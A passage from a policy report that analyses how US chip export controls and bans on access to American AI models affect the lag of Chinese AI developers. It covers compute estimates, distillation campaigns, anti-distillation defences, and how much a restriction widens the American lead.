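By the end of 2025, the controls had withheld up to about two-fifths of the computing power that Chinese companies would otherwise have had. If they withheld between a quarter and two-fifths, restoring it would give Chinese companies 1.33 to 1.67 times as much computing power. On the same assumptions, that would shorten their lag by one and a half to three months, or by two to four months with fivefold growth. These figures are probably too high, because the formula also predicts a longer total lag than anyone has measured. The effect could be close to zero if Chinese companies would have bought few extra chips without the controls.

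Chinese developers do better than the formula predicts partly because a company that already knows a method works can skip the leader's failed experiments. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their advantage in training may be smaller than their advantage in total chips. Distillation may also explain some of the difference.

### Smaller training runs

The best model's score is a poor measure of a chip shortage, because a developer can keep its main model supplied with chips and cut back elsewhere. Epoch's estimates of how many computing operations each training run took would show any shortage more directly.

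| Model | Release | Training operations (10^24) | Epoch index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

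Epoch AI describes its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the gap between them and the Chinese figures is too large for ordinary errors to explain. The Chinese runs in the table each used less than a third as much computing as GPT-4, which was trained almost three years before the last of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights are unpublished, may have used 15 × 10^24 operations, still less than GPT-4.

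China had enough chips in total for larger training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million H800 hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, according to its technical report. A run the size of GPT-5's would need 20 times as much, or about 56 million hours, which 20,000 such chips could supply in under four months. Tencent's lease in Japan alone provides more computing power than that. But each company had to divide its own chips between experiments, training and customers, and some may have judged that a bigger run wasn't worth the money.

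By mid-2026 Chinese developers were building much larger models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. A higher parameter count makes a model harder to serve. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 35 H100s just to hold its weights in memory. It doesn't require a proportionally larger training run, however, because these models use only some of their parameters at a time.

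### Late releases, rationing and low prices

Some Chinese models have been released late. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu allegedly delayed models because it lacked chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a successor to its reasoning model R1 after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use those chips, so both Beijing's wish for self-reliance and the American controls contributed to that delay.

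Chinese developers have also struggled to meet demand for their models. In January 2026 Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. American companies, including Anthropic, also run short of capacity, so rationing alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage.

Low prices for Chinese models do not rule out a chip shortage. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage ought to raise prices, but DeepSeek's methods reduce the cost of each answer, and The Business Times describes a brutal Chinese price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. A company short of chips can also keep prices low and make customers wait.

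DeepSeek's models have become cheaper relative to American models of similar ability. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. Chip controls may have affected DeepSeek's costs, but they did not prevent this improvement.

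### What the developers say

Chinese developers have been fairly open about needing more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company was held back by the ban on advanced chips, never by a lack of money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it.

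Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to next-generation research. Moonshot employees told Reddit users in November 2025 that they trained on H800 chips and that American competitors had better chips and more of them.

These people have reasons to stress the shortage. It excuses weaker models, makes their achievements look more impressive and may encourage the US government to allow more chip sales. But investors and customers also hear these statements, and a developer gains little by telling customers that its model has less knowledge than a competitor's. DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 is the most useful of the statements because it links a specific weakness to a specific lack of computing power. Lin's remark suggests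 that the controls may harm future models more than current ones, since developers can postpone experiments more easily than other uses of chips.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that they forced Chinese developers to invent cheaper methods, and usually cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek said that V3's training run cost less than $6 million. That figure covers only chip rental for the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments. When R1, which was built on V3, became famous in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

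V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the same as Epoch's estimate. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

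The way DeepSeek's design handles data transfer between chips does look like a response to the controls. A mixture-of-experts model has to move a lot of data between chips because its experts sit on different machines, and the H800's slow connections made that difficult. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and transfer data at the same time. Engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do this.

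The other methods are harder to credit to the controls. American researchers developed the mixture-of-experts design years earlier, and every developer wants cheaper training. Chinese companies may be better at reducing training costs, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 5 points higher on Epoch's index than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The two models were released within two weeks of each other and had almost exactly the same amount of training. However, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to give away its best work.

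Supporters of the controls reply that efficient methods help whoever has more chips. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that doubles what a chip can do, American developers can use it too, and the ratio between the two sides' effective computing power stays the same. This is mostly right, though methods for coping with slow connections between chips are worth less to companies that have fast ones. A developer would improve its relative position by keeping a technique secret, but DeepSeek published its main ones.

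Efficiency improvements do help a rival build a model with a given ability, such as attacking a company's network, because each improvement lowers the number of chips needed. The leader's greater computing power doesn't change that. Chip controls are therefore better suited to keeping a rival behind than to stopping it from gaining a particular ability.

### Controls and China's open models

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that the controls also changed how Chinese developers work. When access to foreign chips and closed models is uncertain, models that anyone can copy and run locally become more valuable. They therefore expected Chinese programmers to turn to such models after each new American policy.

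To test this, they counted forks, which are copies programmers make of a software project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked at the five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chip production, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared language-model projects with other projects, and compared activity associated with China to activity associated with the United States. After the events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one. The difference is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks.

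The study has serious weaknesses. It assigns forks to countries by the hour of the day and counts 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records are, the Chinese group also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. The five weeks after the December 2024 controls include the release of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December, which would have increased copying in China even without the controls.

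Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power and memory relative to American researchers. This fits the argument that scarcity encouraged efficiency. But their measure compares the number of papers on the subject, not the share of each country's AI papers that cover it, so rapid growth in Chinese AI research of every kind would produce the same result.

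The paper claims only that the trends are consistent with a response to the controls, and notes that both governments favoured open-source AI before the restrictions tightened. It doesn't measure whether open publication made Chinese models better. A developer short of chips has a reason to publish its weights, since other companies can then supply the hardware to run them. That can't be the only motive, because Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, published more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

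## Has restricting access to American models slowed Chinese developers?

The restrictions have probably not slowed Chinese developers much, because they have not kept them out. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access to their models in China. OpenAI tightened its rules in July 2024, and Anthropic did so in September 2025. Since then, according to Anthropic and three US security agencies, Chinese developers have collected huge numbers of answers from American models. An effective ban might put Chinese developers a few months further behind, but neither company's ban has worked well enough to test that.

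### What a rival gets from access

American models give a Chinese developer material for distillation. An effective ban would stop the developer from collecting answers from new models, but the developer would keep the answers it already had. It could also collect answers from open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Some of the best open-weight models are American, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese programmers had adopted American open models extensively. Old models also stay useful for a long time. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

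Staff at a Chinese developer can use an American model to write code, find bugs and help plan experiments. A ban takes that help away at once, but they can switch to a Chinese model, so they lose only the difference between the two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the American model makes a team 30 per cent more productive than it would be with no assistant, and the Chinese one makes it 20 per cent more productive. Work that took 12 months with the American model would take 13 with the Chinese one. The loss would be larger if American models became much better than Chinese ones at AI research itself.

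A Chinese developer with access to the best American model can also give both models its own private test questions and see where its model does worse. Otherwise, it has to rely on published scores and independent evaluations, which may not cover the weaknesses it cares about. An American model can also grade a Chinese model's work during training, though an open-weight model can do that too, probably less well.

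Once a model launches publicly, rivals can learn from the news that its method works, even if they are banned from using it. That knowledge may be worth more to them than using the product. *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who thought DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

### How distillation works

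The developer first picks an ability, such as fixing faulty code, and gathers thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows. It then throws out the bad answers. It can check code by running it and maths by comparing the final number with a known solution. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

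For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to answer similar questions in the way the teacher would.

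Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes this use of a teacher to produce training data as somewhat different from the original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech models. In that method, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which contain more information than its single answer. An outside customer usually sees only the teacher's text.

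A teacher model can also write tasks for reinforcement learning or score the student model's attempts at them. Because the student learns from its own scored attempts, it can in principle become better than its teacher.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical small project. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

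A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The American company's chips produce the answer. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) therefore treats distillation as a way round the chip controls. It is only a partial way round them, since the developer still needs chips to train the student model and serve its customers.

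### The bans of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic starting on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free usage of their own models and help with switching to them. The block was never complete, because Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible customers of its cloud service in China.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so the block did not prevent the most celebrated Chinese advance so far. DeepSeek might have done better with open access, but the block probably did not deprive Chinese developers of much. OpenAI first released a version of o1 in September 2024, so whoever collected the 5,000 answers used in Shanghai did so while the block was in force. That person may not have been in China, since researchers can easily share a set of answers.

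Anthropic's ban of September 2025 went further by covering Chinese-controlled companies wherever they were based. Zhipu again offered to move the affected customers to its own models. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from a Washington think tank, reports that in mid-2026 Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code and switch to Alibaba's own Qoder, which suggests that some of them had kept using Claude Code after the ban.

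China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had separately warned of a security vulnerability in Claude Code. Alibaba's instruction also came after Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude. Chinese institutions thus had their own reasons to avoid an American tool, as they did with the H200 chip. ICAS describes a faster shift among Chinese cloud and AI companies towards domestic and open-source products.

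Neither episode is a good test of whether a ban slows a rival. A good test would compare developers who lost access on a known date with similar developers who kept it. But the rules covered every Chinese developer at once, and an unknown number of them kept using the models. The capability lag has shown no clear trend since then. We would expect that if developers got around the bans, but also if the bans worked and other improvements made up for the loss.

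### The evidence that developers got access anyway

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Mint's *Why 'distillation' has become the scariest word for AI companies*. It repeated the charge in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. OpenAI said it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees (The News, carrying a Reuters report) and had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). The published extracts of the memo give no numbers.

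Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, is much more specific. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence and traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models the same month.

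On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists what the agencies say each one took.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic in February 2026 | The agencies' allegation in September 2026 |
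|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| Alibaba | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Reasoning and coding abilities, late 2025 to early 2026 |
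| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic's figures alone are therefore little evidence that DeepSeek's success came from Claude, though DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models.

The agencies also criticised DeepSeek's well-known claim that V3's training run cost $5.6 million, because it left out the cost of distilled data. Such data is cheap to buy, though. If each of the 150,000 exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have paid about $6,000. On the same assumptions, MiniMax would have paid about $520,000 for its 13 million exchanges. Long coding sessions could cost several times more, but still far less than a large training run. The omission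 matters because producing equally good data without a teacher model could have cost DeepSeek a great deal more.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) attributes the American campaign to deeper unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

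The double-standards argument is fair about distillation itself. The practice is not illegal, and anyone may learn from a model whose developer publishes it for that purpose. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic also alleges fraud. The Chinese ministry defended the technique without addressing either point. The Straits Times reported that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

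All the figures for the secret campaigns come from the companies that complain of them or from the US government. Anthropic supports chip controls, so it has an interest in arguing, as it does in the same post, that the controls look ineffective only because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. Reuters' review of Chinese documents is more independent, and shows that Chinese companies and universities train on American models' answers and write about it openly. However, the projects it describes are mostly small and don't show how much China's best models depend on the practice. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation in general without instructing companies to distil American models. The US agencies claim only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

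### How much ability a student gains

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and another only on answers from R1, drawn from a set of about 800,000. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47 per cent and the second 72.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that a small model can improve more by training on a stronger model's answers than through extensive reinforcement learning.

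DeepSeek's distillation of R1 is weaker evidence about copying Claude or GPT, because DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning, whereas American companies hide or summarise much of theirs. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models still gained some real ability when trained on the summaries that commercial frontier models provide. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million also far outnumbered the examples DeepSeek used, though perhaps only a small part of them were good enough to train on.

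Distillation doesn't always help. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested many combinations of teacher, student and task. Most students improved, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before distillation. One suspected reason is that a very small student can't follow a very strong teacher and would learn more from a weaker one. This effect appeared in some cases but not consistently.

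The amount of data also limits what a developer can copy. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. That may be enough to teach a model how to approach a coding task, but it can't supply broad knowledge of the world. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that distillers cannot replicate an American model's full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

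### Does distillation explain why China is so close?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The September advisory calls it the core of these companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

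We can roughly estimate the most that restricting access could slow Chinese developers. A simple calculation from America's advantage in computing power suggests that China should be 10 to 14 months behind, but the measured lag is about six and a half months, or roughly three and a half to seven and a half months shorter. Distillation is only one of the likely reasons. If it accounts for between a quarter and half of the difference, it shortens the lag by about one to four months. Even a perfect ban would lengthen the lag by less than that, since Chinese developers would still have open-weight models and the answers they had already collected from American ones. These figures indicate only the scale of the effect, because the fractions are guesses and the calculation behind the 10 to 14 months is crude.

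MiniMax's behaviour gives a hint of how much the newest model is worth. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, presumably because it expected better material. But it apparently left the rest where it was, which suggests that an older model was good enough for many purposes.

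Release dates are harder to interpret. AI Under Heaven notes that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with new abilities. Chinese developers could produce that pattern by collecting the American model's answers on launch day and training on them, or by seeing that customers liked a new feature and building their own version without ever using the American model.

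Some people in China think the habit of copying hurts the country. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its AI division to distil any outside company's models. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also warned that too much reliance on distillation could stifle original work.

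If they are right, an effective ban might slow Chinese developers for a year or two and then leave them stronger, as critics say of the chip controls. I don't put much weight on this argument, because a company can both copy and do original research. DeepSeek is accused of distilling American models and has also invented methods that the rest of the industry uses. A company that saves months by copying one ability can use the time and chips to develop something new.

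### Have safeguards reduced distillation?

Anthropic has built systems that look for suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on some types of account and begun sharing information with other companies. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. In its post, Anthropic doesn't report how much any of this reduced distillation. The agencies listed campaigns that ran until the middle of 2026, so the defences had evidently not ended distillation by then, though they may have made it slower and more expensive.

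Researchers have measured some defences in the laboratory, mostly by altering the reasoning that a model displays:

- *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent without making the teacher worse. Stronger students suffered more, perhaps because they learned the corrupted patterns better.
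- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that keeps the information a human reader needs and still harmed students of up to 32 billion parameters.
- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) criticises two earlier defences because the altered text often looks odd, which lets a distiller find it and remove it.

These tests usually assume that the student trains on everything it receives, but Allouah and colleagues let the student give some answers more weight than others. Let π(y) be the probability that an undefended model gives answer y, and let v(y) be how much that answer would help a student. In their analysis, the developer's best defence multiplies each answer's probability by e^(−λv), which makes the most instructive answers rarer. The student's best response is to multiply each answer's weight in training by e^(ηv). Each answer's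 overall weight is then proportional to π(y)e^((η−λ)v). If both sides measure usefulness in the same way and η equals λ, the adjustments cancel and the student learns as if there were no defence.

The developer can't distort its model's answers much without annoying paying customers, and a student model can give weight only to the answers it receives. On two sets of mathematics problems, student models trained on well-chosen examples were about 50 per cent more accurate than other students against the best existing defences. Defences also use computing power, which is a heavy burden for a company short of chips. On the easier set, the method that Allouah and colleagues propose had an overhead of about 1.6 times the model's running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative.

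The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowing it. A company that publicly did this might also lose honest customers, who couldn't be sure they were getting what they paid for.

The threat of sanctions may have done more than any technical defence. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. In April a House committee had advanced a bill, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), that would have the government list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. AI Under Heaven, citing The Information, reports that ByteDance banned distillation to avoid angering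 the White House. Reuters' source says that other Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. These companies depend to varying degrees on foreign customers, chips or investors, so sanctions could hurt them. Lawfare, however, doubted in the spring that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

### What it would take to measure the delay

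Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor Reuters' review estimates how many months an access ban delays a Chinese developer. Jin and colleagues measured the copying of open software, not the speed of model development, and they didn't study either access ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the missing data. Their records should show how much suspected Chinese use fell after each cut-off and how soon it recovered. If it hardly fell, the bans were too weak to have caused a delay. If one developer lost nearly all its access for several months and another did not, researchers could compare their next models, especially in the abilities each had been copying. They could also compare ByteDance, which gave up outside distillation, with competitors that allegedly continued, but they would have to allow for ByteDance having far more money and chips than most of them.

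An experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on answers from the newest American model, and another copy on answers from the best open-weight model. The difference between the two copies would show how much access to the American model adds beyond what is available elsewhere. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models improved by about a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so if the first copy scored three points higher, access would be worth about three months of progress. The experiment wouldn't measure how much an American coding assistant helps a developer's staff. To measure that, a laboratory would have to give some teams the American tool and others a Chinese one, and time their work.

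## When does a restriction widen the lead?

A restriction widens the lead if it delays the rival by more months than it delays the restricting country's own best developer:

change in lead = rival's delay − home country's delay

A ban that delays the rival by four months and the home country by one adds three months to the lead, although the home country still gets its next model a month late. The lead is the gap between the best developers in each country, so if an order ruined Anthropic's finances while OpenAI had an equally good model, the American lead would hardly change.

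### A model that counts only computing power

The formula that gives a rival's lag from its share of computing power also gives the delay from a restriction. If computing power grows by a factor g each year and a developer loses a fraction f of its own, the delay is the time that growth takes to make up the loss:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With g = 5, a 10 per cent loss of computing power causes a delay of 0.105/1.609 = 0.065 years, or about 0.8 months.

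Better methods shorten the delay. Woodward and Rogoyski report that such improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with fivefold growth in computing power, this makes g about 14, provided the developer gets the new methods as early as everyone else.

| Share of computing power lost | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 14 |
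|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 10 months |

The last row also gives the lag of a rival that has a tenth of the leader's computing power.

In this model, the lead widens whenever the rival loses proportionally more than the home country. Suppose American developers have ten million chips, Chinese developers have one million, and Nvidia sells China 100,000 that would otherwise have gone to Americans. China gains 10 per cent, which moves it forward about three weeks, while the Americans lose 1 per cent, which sets them back two days. To restore the ten-to-one ratio, the Americans would need to replace the 100,000 chips and add another million.

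The profit from selling one chip to China can't buy ten chips for the United States, which seriously weakens the argument that these sales pay for American progress. The argument could still hold if the profit funded research that improved every later chip, but then the American lead would grow only if China couldn't buy the improved chips.

The June shutdown had little effect on the home side. The missed sales, roughly estimated at $230 million, equal 0.3 per cent of the computing bill that Anthropic faces in the year from October 2026. Cutting its computing power by that share would have set the company back by less than a day. A permanent loss of $14 billion a year, a fifth of the same bill, would set it back by 1.7 months if it neither borrowed nor sold shares to fill the gap.

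Slower growth in a developer's computing power does more harm than a one-time loss because the delay increases every year. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the developer falls another 0.8 months behind schedule each year, or almost four months over five years. Shutting out foreign researchers could slow the restricting country's own developers in this way, since those researchers find many of the methods for getting more out of the same computing power. Withholding chipmaking machines could slow the rival by limiting the growth of its chip output.

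### Why the observed lag is shorter

For a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the model predicts a lag of 17 months. Epoch measured a lag of about four months in early 2026, and other tests found up to eight. With g = 5, a four-month lag would mean that China had 58 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which no estimate supports. Including improvements in methods reduces the predicted lag to 10 months, which is still longer than the measured lags.

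The computing power that American developers use to serve customers can't explain the whole mismatch. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the operations that Epoch tentatively estimates for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index five months after GPT-5's release. Copying and published research, which the model leaves out, probably explain much of the rest.

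The mismatch has two possible explanations with different implications for policy, and we can't tell from the lag alone which is right. If copying gives Chinese developers a fixed head start of 13 months, losing 30 per cent of their computing power still delays them by the full 2.7 months. If computing power matters less than the model assumes, every predicted delay shrinks in proportion, and the same loss delays them by about 0.6 months.

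The November 2026 rule on rented chips could help show which reading is right. If the rule removes a third of China's computing power, the lag would grow by about three months under the first reading and about three weeks under the second. Measurements of the lag differ by four months, so researchers would need to run the same tests before and after the rule takes effect.

### When a ban covers allies

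In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports strict chip controls. Four days after the order against Anthropic, McGuire complained that Canadians could not use American models while loopholes let the chips behind those models go to China. Two weeks earlier, BIS had closed the loophole for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

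According to McGuire, another gap remained because the government was not enforcing a separate rule, which required anyone ordering an advanced chip from a factory such as TSMC's to show that it wasn't an AI chip or get a licence. A front company in Malaysia could therefore order chips for a Chinese designer, and TSMC could make them unless it clearly knew who the real customer was.

McGuire's comparison fits the model well. Barring Canadians from American AI models takes nothing from Chinese developers and costs American ones some revenue, while filling a front company's chip order gives China computing power. McGuire still wants to bar Chinese companies from American AI models worldwide, because their laboratories use them to speed up their own research.

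McGuire also expects the United States to release its best models in tiers, first to the government and the largest American companies and later to close allies, as it does with advanced weapons. Chatham House reports that governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI at the G7. Selective access gives Washington something to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If such conditions keep chips or know-how from China, they may delay China more than the ban itself does.

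"Fable of the Mythos Saga," a July 2026 Peterson Institute post cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, argues that improvised model controls could help China. Martin Chorzempa of the institute had already predicted that the order would benefit open models. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

A small shift of customers could matter, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If 1 per cent of the American companies' revenue moved to the Chinese firms, they would earn about 10 per cent more from AI. If they spent all of the extra revenue on computing power, and their computing power also grew by about 10 per cent, they would advance by three weeks.

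But many customers who leave will choose another American supplier or run a Chinese model for free. Chinese developers also can't easily use extra revenue to get more chips while the chip controls last. The institute's warning is plausible, but the effect so far is probably small.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, proposes denying advanced abilities to rivals while keeping American models open to everyone else. He points out that more users give a developer more feedback, and that other companies then build software around its models. If foreign users were banned, the developer would lose those benefits as well as the revenue. This distinction between rivals and other users is sensible, although Chinese developers can reach an open service through accounts in other countries.

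Jamison's doubts about chip controls are less convincing. He relies partly on a report that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at hacking. But British government tests found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was months behind the frontier.

### Tighter chip controls, or none

Feith wants Congress to close all of China's routes to advanced chips at once. The bills he supports would limit direct sales, require chipmakers to help detect smuggling, extend export law to rented chips, and push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines. He considers the machines perhaps the most important part, since a finished chip gives China computing power today but a machine lets it make chips for years. In the model, withholding chips is a single loss for China, while withholding machines slows growth.

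We can estimate what better enforcement might achieve from the number of smuggled chips. Feith cites an estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and calls it about a third of China's total. The share is a third only if the total excludes rented chips, and just over a fifth if it includes them. With g = 5, removing just over a fifth of the total would delay China by about two months, and removing a third would delay it by three. The government can't confiscate chips already in China, so these figures show what stopping future smuggling on the same scale might achieve.

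The proposal passes the test on current evidence because the cost at home would be low while Nvidia has other buyers. Feith goes further and treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls are working. Both are evidence that Chinese companies want more chips, but not of how many months the shortage has delayed them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose both chip and model controls. They argue that the gap narrowed during three years of chip restrictions, and that the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper, open alternative. But Chinese developers might have caught up faster with more chips.

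The computing model ignores the possible cost of Chinese retaliation against a chip restriction. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries and power equipment, none of which American export rules can reach. If Beijing withheld these goods, it could delay American data centres.

According to Feith, the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions in 2025 to firms at least half owned by a listed company, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. The rule would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries. Schneider says the administration fears that any new control could lead China to limit rare earth exports. Whether a tighter control widens the lead may therefore depend on how China responds, and the sources give no estimate of the effect in months.

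William Reinsch, a former export official, writes in his CSIS column that controlling too little lets a rival acquire useful technology, while controlling too much costs American companies the revenue they need for new products and encourages foreigners to build substitutes. He thinks hawks wrongly assume that American technology will always be better, and that advocates of exports ignore how much of it will leak to China and Russia. He doubts that any policy gets the balance right.

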